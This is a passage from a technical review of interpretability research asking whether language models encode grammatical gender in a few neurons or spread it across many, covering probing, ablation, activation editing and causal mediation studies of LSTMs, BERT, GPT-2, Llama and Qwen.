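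If later layers compensate in proportion to the edit, that compensation is already part of **w**, since a neuron's weight is its net effect after later layers have subtracted their share. Compensation is an additional obstacle only if it grows faster than the edit or starts beyond some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found the reverse at extreme values, where the response levelled off. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven transformer families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. Amplifying that addition strengthened the correction, but beyond about twice the normal strength the correction began to weaken. The researchers suggest this may be why some edits work only at many times a feature's natural strength.

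Backups could still produce diminishing returns. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads from a transformer one at a time and found that the backup response increased as more heads were removed. If something similar happened with gender, changing each additional neuron would have less effect than changing the one before.

All of these studies used transformers, and most edited layers that had many more above them. Bau and colleagues edited the top layer of an LSTM encoder after it had finished processing the sentence, so only the decoder could have compensated for the edit, and they did not test whether it did.

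### What the argument does and does not establish

If a model encodes gender with nearly equal weights across many neurons, an edit to a few of them will either have little effect on gender or have to change those neurons a lot, which will probably disturb other properties. This doesn't show that any model encodes gender this way. The failure of an edit to five neurons doesn't show it either, because the edit may have used the wrong neurons or the wrong values.

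The same argument implies that gender is still easy to edit along its direction, **w**. A displacement of length D along **w** is enough however many neurons share the weight, and it leaves every property at right angles to **w** unchanged. Properties whose directions overlap with gender would still shift, as superposition predicts. Later layers may also compensate for an edit along a direction. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added vectors to a transformer's activations and found that their effect along the added direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a 70-billion-parameter model pushed off topic stopped and returned to the subject in 3.8% of cases while the push was still active.

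Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer an explanation for both the resistance and the successes. They found that later layers pull disturbed activations back towards regions that natural activations occupy, and that edits along a direction work by moving an activation from one region to another. The distance to the next region varies by word, and they got better results by adjusting the strength of each edit to match that distance.

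A few neurons can have effects far out of proportion to their number, which is the main exception to the arithmetic. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, made three transformers perform tasks such as translating a word into French without giving them any examples. Changing between 1 and 64 coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, fewer than 0.1% of the total, was typically enough. They searched repeatedly for the best coordinates and the best change to each. Some coordinates that a linear estimate ranked among the most helpful made the right answer less likely, and the best strength for a change to one coordinate depended on how another was changed. Bau and colleagues used a simpler method, with one formula for all five neurons, so their 21% may be well below what changing five neurons could achieve. But Ernst and colleagues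 switched on tasks rather than changing one word's gender, so their results don't show that the same method would work for gender.

### Predictions

The main testable prediction of the distribution hypothesis is that success should rise steadily as researchers edit more neurons. In the 500-neuron layer with equal weights and a standard deviation of D/4, the share of masculine words that end up on the feminine side of the cut-off would be as follows.

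| Neurons edited | Each moved by its usual difference | Each moved by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 6% |
| 20 | 3% | 42% |
| 45 | 5% | 98% |
| 250 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | 98% | nearly 100% |

By contrast, Bau and colleagues' success rate peaked at 21% with five neurons. On the same assumptions, 21% corresponds to raising g by about 0.3D. Five equally weighted neurons could do that only if each moved by more than five standard deviations. So either the edits were extreme or the five neurons held much more than 1% of the squared weight. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the decoder distinguishes the genders as well as this imaginary layer does and always produces a suitable feminine word.

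Redundancy or stable regions would produce a different curve, with little change at first and then a jump. Yavuz shows how to distinguish the two curves. For each riddle, he tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 hidden units and measured the model's preference between the two answers, which can change even when the answer doesn't. In the *Lion King* example, the preference shifted smoothly as he added units. Across riddles, a subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its units' separate effects. A count of successes alone, like the one Bau and colleagues published, can hide such gradual progress.

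With equal weights, the choice of neurons should also make little difference, and the most predictive neuron should be only slightly more predictive than the next. The results on Yavuz's riddles contradict the first prediction, because 12 random units never changed an answer. For the same change in gender, side effects should also shrink as the edit includes more neurons, because more of the displacement then lies along **w**.

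The most direct test compares two edits of equal length, one to only a few neurons and one along **w**. If distribution is the obstacle, the edit along **w** should succeed where the other fails. If both fail even at lengths well above D, the obstacle is something else, such as compensation by later layers or the lack of a suitable word of the other gender.

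## How many neurons does it take to read gender from a model?

Researchers can test whether gender is more distributed than tense without editing a model. They train probes on increasingly large sets of neurons and record how many neurons a probe needs to predict each property nearly as well as a probe trained on the whole layer. If Bau and colleagues were right, probes should need more neurons for gender than for tense. Studies since 2018, mostly of transformers, give that prediction little support. They also show that the best neurons for reading a property are often not the best ones to edit.

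### Searching for the best set of neurons

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell call this search for the coordinates that hold a property "intrinsic probing" in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020).

A layer of 768 neurons has about 10⁷⁹ different sets of 50, too many to test. A greedy search tests far fewer. It finds the most informative single neuron, then the neuron that adds the most information to that one, and so on. Reaching 50 neurons still means testing about 37,000 sets, and training a new probe for each would take far too long.

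Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of a property, such as feminine, it describes the activations of words with that value by a multivariate normal distribution with mean μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a word with activations **h** has the value v:

p(v | **h**) ∝ p(v) × N(**h**; μᵥ, Σᵥ),

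where p(v) is the share of words with that value and the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. To probe a few neurons, one deletes the entries for all the others from μᵥ and Σᵥ. What remains is exactly the distribution that the full model implies for those few, so no retraining is necessary.

They scored each set of neurons by normalised mutual information, 1 − H(V | **h**)/H(V). Here H(V) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(V | **h**) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 0 means the neurons give no information about the property, and 1 means they determine it completely. Accuracy can mislead when one value is much more common than the others. For Latin, the probe's accuracy was slightly above 65%, but always guessing the most common value would have given 65%, and the mutual information was close to zero.

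### Results for 36 languages

The texts covered 36 languages and came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences annotated for grammar. Gender was one of the properties in 25 of those languages, but not in English. In Danish, Dutch and Swedish, the distinction was between neuter and a "common" gender that covers both masculine and feminine nouns.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed two kinds of word vector. FastText gives each word a single vector of 300 numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. For multilingual BERT, a transformer, the neurons were the 768 coordinates of the last layer's output. On average over all languages and properties, about 10 dimensions were enough for fastText and about 35 for BERT, in the sense that adding more helped little. With only two dimensions, fastText scored 0.306, about twice as much as BERT, but with 50 the gap shrank to 0.053.

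They concluded that fastText concentrates grammatical information while BERT disperses it. As a share of the vector, the difference is small, since 10 of fastText's 300 dimensions is 3.3% and 35 of BERT's 768 is 4.6%. Whether 35 neurons is "a few" or "many" depends on their use. Bau and colleagues, for example, found no benefit in editing more than five of the 500 LSTM units in a layer, and 4.6% of that layer would be 23 units.

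With 50 dimensions, fastText held more information than BERT about most properties, but less about gender, number and animacy. For gender, this may be because the sentence sometimes determines it, as in *el artista* and *la artista*, and fastText has only one vector for *artista*. This result isn't evidence for or against the conjecture, because it compares two models on the same property, while the conjecture compares two properties in the same model. For tense, two BERT neurons were enough to largely separate present from past in English, but English has no grammatical gender to compare.

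The results do count against an even spread. If all 768 neurons reflected a two-valued property equally strongly, with independent noise, and together sorted 98% of words correctly, any 50 of them would sort only about 70% correctly. But Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that using all the neurons was little or no more accurate than using the best 50. Their probe may partly explain this, because it assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, and they don't always do so. Antverg and Belinkov later found that for some properties the probe's accuracy falls as neurons are added.

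### Properties with many members or many values

The closest evidence for the kind of model Bau and colleagues used comes from a companion study by largely the same group, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018). Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe on the LSTM units of translation models and counted how many of the highest-weighted units made up 25% of the total weight for each tag. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen units. Full stops took fewer than ten, and the names of months only a couple.

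They suggested that open classes, which readily take in new words, are more distributed than closed ones. Gender belongs to nouns and tense to verbs, which are both open classes, so this pattern gives no reason to expect one to be more distributed than the other.

Dalvi and colleagues tested detailed grammatical tags that combine several properties (one French tag stands for a verb in the future tense, third person singular), and did not report gender separately. A probe trained on all the units of a translation model predicted the French tags with 88.0% accuracy. One trained on the top 10% of units reached 73.5%, and one trained on the bottom 10% reached 65.8%, so even the lowest-ranked units held a good deal of information. That information may have been more about which word was present than about grammar, since giving each word its most frequent tag would have scored 89.5%, more than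 any of these probes.

The number of values a property can take also matters. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced the Gaussian probe with one that makes no assumption about how activations are distributed. It averages over all possible sets of neurons C:

p(v | **h**) = Σ p(v | **h**, C) p(C).

Nobody could compute that sum directly, so training repeatedly draws a random set of neurons, zeroes the rest, and adjusts a linear classifier to do well with what is left. Training also adjusts how often each neuron is drawn, favoring the more useful ones. The result is a single classifier that works tolerably with any set of neurons.

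They used it to compare gender in the last layer of multilingual BERT across four languages. The probe recovered more of the gender information in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three. For Russian and Polish, the score also rose more slowly as they added neurons, so they inferred that gender is more dispersed in those languages.

The difference in how many neurons a probe needs is real, but it may not reflect how BERT stores each gender. Distinguishing three classes usually takes more information, and so more neurons, than distinguishing two, even if each distinction is equally concentrated. A fair comparison between gender and tense therefore needs a language where both have the same number of values. Spanish comes close, with two genders and, in the data Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used, two tenses.

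### How many neurons carry the information?

A probe can sometimes read a property from a small subset of the neurons that carry it. If a layer stores redundant copies of a word's gender, the probe needs only one copy.

Results from Stańczak and colleagues show how much repetition there is. For six properties, each in a different language, they drew random sets of neurons and trained a separate probe on each set. One property was gender in Portuguese, and the others were number, case, voice and, in two languages, tense. The average scores were as follows.

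| Neurons drawn at random | Share of the 768 | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.10 |
| 50 | 6.5% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.52 |
| 250 | 33% | 0.70 |
| 500 | 65% | 0.79 |
| 768 | 100% | 0.81 |

A random third of the neurons in BERT's last layer held 0.70 of the grammatical information on average, compared with 0.81 for all of them. Two such thirds with no neurons in common would each hold about 0.70. Since together they can't hold more than 1, they must share at least 0.40. The layer therefore repeats much of its grammatical information, but the averages don't show whether it repeats gender more than tense.

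In BERT, then, the best 35 or so neurons are enough to read most of the gender information a probe can find, and hundreds of others carry some of the same information. Counting how few neurons a probe needs shows how concentrated the information is in the best ones, but not how much would be left if someone changed them.

### Neurons shared between languages

If a layer spread gender perfectly evenly across its neurons, the "top 50" would be arbitrary, and the top 50 for Spanish and Russian would overlap only by chance. In a layer of 768 neurons, they would share about three.

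*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) measured the overlap for 43 languages in the last layers of multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, another multilingual transformer. On average, two languages shared about ten of their top 50 neurons (20%). The next table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

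| Property | Pairs compared | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |

In all three models, languages shared neurons for gender more often than for tense, and for number more often than for either. This order seems to contradict Bau and colleagues' conjecture, but it is weak evidence. Two languages could each concentrate tense in a few neurons without using the same ones. Related languages also shared neurons more often than unrelated ones, so the mix of languages affects the percentages.

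These overlaps come from probes, so they don't show that the models use the shared neurons. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) looked for neurons that affect agreement when changed. It found that these neurons also overlap across languages in models that predict the next word.

### Counting selective neurons

Another approach is to count the neurons that respond mainly to one gender. Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, did this for ParsBERT, a transformer trained only on Persian. They gave it sentences in eight other languages and recorded how often each neuron (a coordinate of a layer's output) was active on masculine, feminine and neuter words. They kept the neurons with the lowest entropy, meaning those whose activity was most concentrated on one gender, and assigned each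 to that gender.

In nearly every layer, most of the selective neurons were selective for neuter, and few were selective for masculine or feminine. The researchers suggest that a small count means the selectivity is concentrated in a few units, but they warn that the model may instead spread the information over shared neurons that respond to several things, none of them selective enough to count. The count is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't establish whether masculine and feminine are localised or distributed.

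Persian also has no grammatical gender, so training on Persian didn't require ParsBERT to learn it. In the same study, neuter had by far the most selective neurons, but a probe could recover no information about gender for German or Russian, the only two test languages with neuter nouns. So a property can have many selective neurons even when a probe can't read it from the model.

In larger models, the count also depends on the text. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* compared the gender neurons its method selected in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on two datasets. On one dataset, it selected very few neurons in Llama, mainly in the first layer and the last few layers. Other methods tended to select neurons in later layers, and masking those neurons gave worse results. This shows that the number of gender neurons found depends partly on how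 one looks for them. The study concerns gender in generated text about people, so it has little bearing on the grammatical gender of words like *mesa* and *libro*.

### From reading to editing

Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. To separate the quality of the ranking from that of the probe, they paired each ranking with a different probe, for 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with randomly chosen neurons, or even with the worst ones first, than a linear probe did with its own best neurons. A high score can therefore reflect a good probe more than a good choice of neurons.

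The Gaussian probe did well partly by memorising words. When Antverg and Belinkov gave each word an arbitrary label, the Gaussian probe learned the labels better than the linear probe did. Memorising is a particular problem for gender because most nouns have only one. A probe that identifies *mesa* from its activations can output "feminine" even if none of the neurons it uses carries gender as such. The study of 43 languages avoided this problem by using different words for training and testing, so that no form of a word appeared in both.

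The other weakness is that a probe can rely on information the model ignores. Antverg and Belinkov checked this by applying their shifting method, described earlier, to layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. The neurons were again coordinates of a layer's output. They shifted the top-ranked neuron by eight times the usual difference between the values, and lower-ranked neurons by less. The rest of the model then predicted the word from the altered activations. They counted a prediction as a success if it was the same dictionary word with the other value, such as *rojo* for *roja*, and added neurons until the success rate levelled off.

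Two of the three neuron rankings tested came from the linear and Gaussian probes. The third put the neurons with the largest difference in average activation first. It usually worked best, with these results:

| Language and property | Success rate (layers 2, 7, 12) | Neurons changed (layers 2, 7, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender | 37%, 33%, 35% | 50, 30, 60 |
| Spanish number | 35%, 25%, 40% | 60, 30, 80 |
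| Spanish tense | 27%, 20%, 33% | 60, 60, 60 |
| French gender | 22%, 17%, 20% | 60, 30, 60 |
| French number | 25%, 20%, 33% | 60, 30, 120 |
| French tense | 13%, 8%, 15% | 70, 70, 90 |

In both languages and all three layers, edits changed gender more often than tense and needed no more neurons. Antverg and Belinkov remarked that some properties seemed harder to control, giving English number and French tense as examples. If anything, the scoring understated how easily gender could be changed, since no edit to a noun of fixed gender such as *mesa* could succeed.

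Gender and tense don't rank the same way in every model. In a BERT model trained only on Spanish, tense changed more often than gender (40 to 57% of the time, against 37 to 41%), although it again took more neurons. In the French results for XLM-R, tense levelled off after 20 to 30 neurons and gender after 30 to 70, but the lower count for tense means little because the edit had changed it only 6 or 7% of the time.

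These results show that gender is not always more dispersed in language models, and that several dozen neurons can be enough to change it. Bau and colleagues could still be right about their own LSTMs, because Antverg and Belinkov changed every word in the sentence that had the property. The article, noun and adjective therefore all changed together, and BERT only had to reproduce a word it had been given.

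The comparison between rankings bears more directly on the 2018 experiment, in which Bau and colleagues chose neurons by how well a Gaussian classifier could read them. The Gaussian method was the best at finding small sets of neurons for a probe to read, but generally the worst at finding neurons to edit. For Spanish gender in the last layer, editing 110 neurons chosen by the Gaussian method changed 16% of words, while editing 60 chosen for the largest difference in averages changed 35%.

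The greedy search may explain part of this gap. A neuron that duplicates one already in the set adds nothing to a prediction, so the search skips it, even if the model uses both. An edit to the selected neurons leaves the duplicates unchanged. The kind of edit also matters. In layer 2, zeroing the 50 neurons with the largest difference for Spanish gender never produced the other gender, while shifting the same number did so in 37% of cases.

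Counting everything in a model that responds to a property can instead overestimate how much must be changed to control it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies how a small transformer, Pythia-70M, makes English verbs agree with their subjects. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Removing certain features from plural nouns made the model produce singular verbs, but the model also marked plural nouns with other features that had no effect on the verb when altered.

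## Has gender been found in a few neurons that the model uses?

Unlike probes, interventions can show which neurons a model relies on. In several models, researchers have found small sets of neurons, from three to a few hundred, that account for most of the gender effect they measured. This is the best evidence against the idea that gender is too widely distributed to control. But some of these experiments only removed gender, and others only changed the odds of *he* and *she* in English. None repeated Bau and colleagues' attempt to give a chosen word the other grammatical gender.

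### Gender agreement in Italian

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) studied 20 LSTM language models trained to predict the next word in Italian Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 1,300 LSTM units, split evenly between two layers.

The test sentences resembled *Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso* ("The boy next to the woman is short"). The adjective has to be masculine to agree with *ragazzo*, although the feminine noun *donna* is closer. The researchers gave a model everything up to *è* and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to *basso* or *bassa*. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and ranked them by the damage this did. Finally, they zeroed the top two together, then the top three, and so on up to the top ten.

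When the two nouns differed in gender, zeroing a single unit sharply lowered average performance on long-distance gender agreement. Zeroing three units, 0.2% of the total, lowered it to 0.56 for masculine subjects and 0.52 for feminine ones, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

In the one model whose top gender unit is described in detail, the unit's memory was positive after a feminine subject and negative after a masculine one, and it kept that sign past the second noun. The unit's outgoing weights also separated masculine adjectives from feminine ones, so the unit could affect the output directly.

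This result is for grammatical gender in a Romance language, in the type of network that Bau and colleagues used. It shows that an LSTM doesn't have to spread gender over many units. Lakretz and colleagues did not test tense, so we can't conclude from their result that gender is as localised as tense. They did test number, and average performance on plural subjects reached chance after two units rather than three.

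The experiment also destroyed agreement without making the models use a chosen gender. With three units set to zero, the models picked the wrong adjective about half the time. An edit that controlled gender would push performance towards zero, because the model would consistently choose the adjective of the other gender. Performance on plural subjects did fall to about 0.1 when more units were set to zero, but only because the models tend to produce singular verbs when they lack information about number. They had no such default for gender. The researchers did not report trying the obvious next step, which was to give the gender unit its usual feminine value after a masculine subject.

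### How an LSTM unit stores gender

In earlier work on an English model of the same design, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, explained how a single unit can carry grammatical number across a sentence. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell. After word t, its value is

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ,

and the unit's activation is hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ). Here c̃ₜ is a candidate for the new value, between −1 and 1. The other three numbers are gates, which lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate fₜ determines how much of the old value remains, the input gate iₜ determines how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate oₜ determines how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network.

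With idealised numbers, a gender unit could handle the Italian sentence as follows.

1. At *ragazzo*, the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1. The old value disappears and the candidate, say −0.9 for masculine, takes its place.
2. During *accanto alla donna*, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0. *Donna* produces a candidate of +0.9, but none of it enters the cell, which stays at −0.9.
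3. Just before the adjective, the output gate is 1. The activation is tanh(−0.9) ≈ −0.72, and the unit's outgoing weights turn this into a higher probability for *basso* than for *bassa*.

The published gate values are for grammatical number. In 19 of the 20 Italian models, the most important number unit followed this pattern. For gender, Lakretz and colleagues showed that the cell's value stayed stable from subject to adjective, as we would expect from this mechanism.

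They speculated that gates lead a network to encode simple properties in a few units, because each gate acts on one unit. If 100 units shared the gender of *ragazzo*, 100 input gates would have to close before *donna* to preserve it. They noted that networks built from other kinds of unit might develop a different mechanism. A transformer, for example, has no memory cell to protect, since its attention heads can retrieve information from the subject when the model reaches the adjective. The encoder that Bau and colleagues edited probably had less need to carry Spanish gender across intervening words, because the decoder could use the encoder's vector for the noun.

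### Long-range and short-range units

In the English model, two units mattered far more than the rest. Zeroing one lowered accuracy from 92% to 48% when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". Zeroing the other lowered accuracy on singular subjects from 87% to 54%. Zeroing either unit made little difference in simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy".

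Other units must therefore carry number over short distances. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except those two. It worked well for several words after the subject, but around the second noun its score fell to almost zero, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier was now consistently wrong, so the units had switched to the number of the latest noun. The researchers found ten of these short-range units in the English model and another ten in one of the Italian models.

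Many units thus encode number, but only a few carry it past another noun. Probing simple sentences would therefore suggest that number is distributed, while ablating units in long sentences would suggest that it is localised. The same may be true of gender, which would explain how probes can find it in so many neurons, but the researchers reported no search for short-range gender units. If such units exist, zeroing the three long-range ones would leave the agreement in a phrase like *il ragazzo basso* largely intact. Most of the agreement that matters when changing one noun in a translation is short-range.

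The Italian study also tested whether the models depend on so few units. If they do, they should be able to keep track of only one distant subject at a time. In *Il figlio che la ragazza accanto ai padri ama evita* ("The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids"), the outer subject, *figlio*, occupies the long-range units until *evita*, so no long-range unit is left to carry the number of *ragazza* past *padri* to *ama*. As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the models did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. Italian speakers also found these sentences hard, but stayed slightly above chance.

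### Choosing the pronoun

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) searched for a small set of LSTM units that would change the pronoun after *because* to *he* or *she*. It learned which values to give the units instead of simply ablating them. It changed the units only at the second word of the sentence, so any effect had to last until the pronoun.

Over ten runs, the search selected five different units in total, averaging fewer than three per run. Two of them appeared in every run. One received a value of 1 for *he* and −1 for *she*. The other received about −1 for both, so it can't have determined which pronoun the model produced. The same method used about five units per run to change a verb's grammatical number, so these results give no reason to think that gender is more distributed than number.

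Most of these edits were as strong as an LSTM unit's range allows. The task also concerned gender bias in English pronouns. Changing *he* to *she* doesn't require a different noun or new endings, unlike most changes of grammatical gender in Spanish.

### Swapping activations in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a family of transformers. They used causal mediation analysis, a method from fields such as medicine. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator, and the analysis separates the effect that passes through it from the rest of the drug's effect. In the GPT-2 study, the input text corresponds to the drug, and the mediator is a neuron, a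 group of neurons or an attention head.

After "The nurse said that", one version of GPT-2 gave *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%. The researchers measured bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the other:

y(nurse) = 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14.

When they replaced *nurse* with *man*, the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, so y(man) ≈ 13.1. They defined three effects.

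- The total effect is the relative change in y when the word changes: 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.
- The direct effect is the relative change when the input says *man* but the mediator keeps the value it had for *nurse*.
- The indirect effect is the relative change when the input still says *nurse* but the mediator takes the value it has for *man*.

The indirect effect is the relevant one for control because it measures how the model's output changes when someone edits the neurons but not the text. Unlike ablation, the edit is meant to push the output toward a particular gender. Each neuron was one coordinate of a layer's output vector, and the researchers changed neurons only at the profession word. They used 169 professions in 17 sentence templates. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

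Vig and colleagues called gender bias "sparse", meaning that a small part of the network accounts for much of the effect. In GPT-2 small, changing the 4% of neurons with the largest individual effects did as much as changing all of them. Of these neurons, 57% were in the embedding layer, which stores the word vectors, or in the first layer above it. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates in each of its 12 layers and in the embedding layer, so 4% is still about 400 neurons.

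The concentration in the lowest layers follows partly from the experiment's design. Replacing all 768 coordinates of the embedding for *nurse* with those for *man* is the same as typing *man*, so it must produce the total effect. A change in a higher layer comes after some attention heads have passed information about *nurse* to later words. GPT-2's layers also add to their input vector instead of replacing it, so a change to one coordinate can persist through the layers above. The researchers saw this as stripes in their charts, where the same coordinate had similar effects in successive layers.

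*Nurse* and *man* also differ in more than gender, since only *nurse* names a profession. An edit that copies hundreds of coordinates from one to the other probably changes both properties, and a measure based on two pronouns can't separate the effects of the two changes.

For attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They then changed *she* to *he*. Changing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The heads' effects were much smaller than those in the profession sentences. The total effect was 0.12 on all the sentences, and 0.25 after the researchers removed those with negative effects and the weakest quarter of the rest.

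### Do the neurons reinforce each other?

The researchers also described gender bias as "synergistic", because the neurons' joint effect was far larger than the sum of their separate effects. The last column below gives the natural logarithm of one plus the joint effect, and is not from their study.

| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | Effect of all neurons together | ln(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
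| GPT-2 distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

Much of this gap may come from measuring each effect as a proportional change in the ratio of *he* to *she*. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply that ratio by 1.05, whatever the others do. Each has an effect of 0.05 alone, so the separate effects add up to 5. Together, the neurons multiply the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131.5, an effect of 130.5. The combined effect is larger even though no neuron strengthens another, because their contributions multiply the ratio and would add up only on a logarithmic scale.

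If that were the whole explanation, the first and last columns of figures would be close. They are close for GPT-2 small and within about a factor of two for the other models. An exact match isn't possible because the published effects are averages over many sentences. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held with other measures of bias, so there may be some real interaction too. But the figures are roughly what we would expect if the neurons contributed to a weighted sum.

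The same arithmetic applies to the attention heads, which the researchers considered largely independent because their joint effect was within about 11% of the sum of their individual effects. The total effect was only 0.25, and an effect that small is nearly the same whether measured as a ratio or a logarithm (ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22). So the contrast between synergistic neurons and independent heads may mostly reflect the size of the effects.

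Either way, changing a few neurons gives little control over gender, because each neuron has a small effect and the large effect appears only when hundreds change together.

### Evidence from other models

The early layers were less dominant in other transformers. Vig and colleagues tested five, including BERT and XLNet, and none showed an effect that peaked in the embedding layer and then dropped as steeply as GPT-2's. The effect declined gradually in most of them, and it rose over the first third of the layers in Transformer-XL. Whether the effect was sparse in BERT's attention heads depended on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

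Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, repeated the neuron analysis on GPT-2 small with the same 169 professions and four templates. The effects of the top 2.5% of neurons were again concentrated in the embedding layer and the layer above it. They also retrained the model in two ways meant to reduce bias, one of which used text with the gendered words swapped. When they did this and fine-tuned versions of the model to detect toxic comments, neurons in those two layers changed most.

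This confirms the original finding, but it isn't independent evidence about other models, and the interventions share the feature that favours low layers. Jeoung and Diesner also report a much smaller average total effect, 2.9 before any retraining compared with 112 in the earlier study. The choice of templates may explain some of the difference, since a few extreme sentences can greatly change an average of ratios.

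Even in GPT-2, the effect was smaller and more evenly spread over the layers for gender-neutral language. Vig and colleagues tested this by replacing the profession with *person* and measuring the probability of *they*. They concluded that the model had not learned a distinct, sparse representation of gender-neutral reference. But the word *they* can also refer to a group, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", so the test may partly have measured plurals.

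### Equal odds with 15 units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, needed far fewer neurons. In GPT-2 medium, they counted each output of the linear layers inside the attention and feed-forward blocks as a unit, which gave about 221,000 units. They ranked the units by how well their activations distinguished sentences that contained *woman* from sentences that didn't, did the same for *man*, and called the best ones expert units. To make the model write about a woman, they fixed the top k *woman* units at their average values for sentences about women, whatever the input.

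They tested this on 1,037 openings such as "The nurse said that", and increased k until the model was equally likely to continue with *she* or *her* as with *he* or *his*. The median k was about 15 units for *woman*, or 0.007% of the total, and about 4 for *man*. Openings with a stronger stereotype required more units. With the *man* units, 16 openings required more than 20, and 15 of those were about nurses. With the *woman* units, the openings that required more than 20 included several about warriors and priests.

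For both "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that", fixing the top 30 units raised the probability of the less expected pronoun more than fixing 30 lower-ranked or random units did. The units were ranked by how well they detected a concept, so in this case the units that were best at detecting a concept were also good for editing. This result is more encouraging than the one Antverg and Belinkov later obtained for grammatical gender in BERT.

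Equal odds are a modest target, however, because an edit that reaches them still produces the old pronoun half the time. Editing 30 units did lead the model to write sentences such as "The nurse said that he was not in the mood", but it also changed what the text was about. In one published example, a warrior now referred to as *she* hopes to be "able to bear children". This is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen the units for detecting talk of women, not for predicting pronouns.

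Suau and colleagues also found that setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept. Fifteen units were enough to introduce gender, but the model could still express it without them, perhaps because other units hold redundant copies. In the Italian LSTMs, by contrast, long-distance agreement depended on three units, which suggests that gender is localised for that task. Nobody tested whether those units could also set the gender.

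### Masking gender units in Llama and Qwen

The most recent of these studies is by You, Nikeghbal and Diesner. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, they looked for feminine, masculine and neutral units among the feed-forward hidden units of two transformers, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They ran sentences of each kind through the models and compared each unit's activations for one gender with its activations for the other two. The comparison combined three scores:

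d = (μ − μ′)/√((σ² + σ′²)/2),

Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p′/(1 − p′)),

r = (μ − μ′)/(|μ′| + ε).

Here μ is the unit's average activation for the gender in question, σ² is the variance of its activation, and p is the share of words for which its activation is positive. The primed letters are the same quantities for the other two genders together, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers assigned a unit to the gender on which it had the highest combined score if it also passed certain thresholds, including a d of at least 0.5 and a Δ of at least 0.7. A Δ of 0.7 means that the odds of the unit being active are about twice as high for that gender.

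A d of 0.5 is not a large difference. If activations are normally distributed, the activation of a unit with a d of exactly 0.5 identifies the correct group only about 60% of the time.

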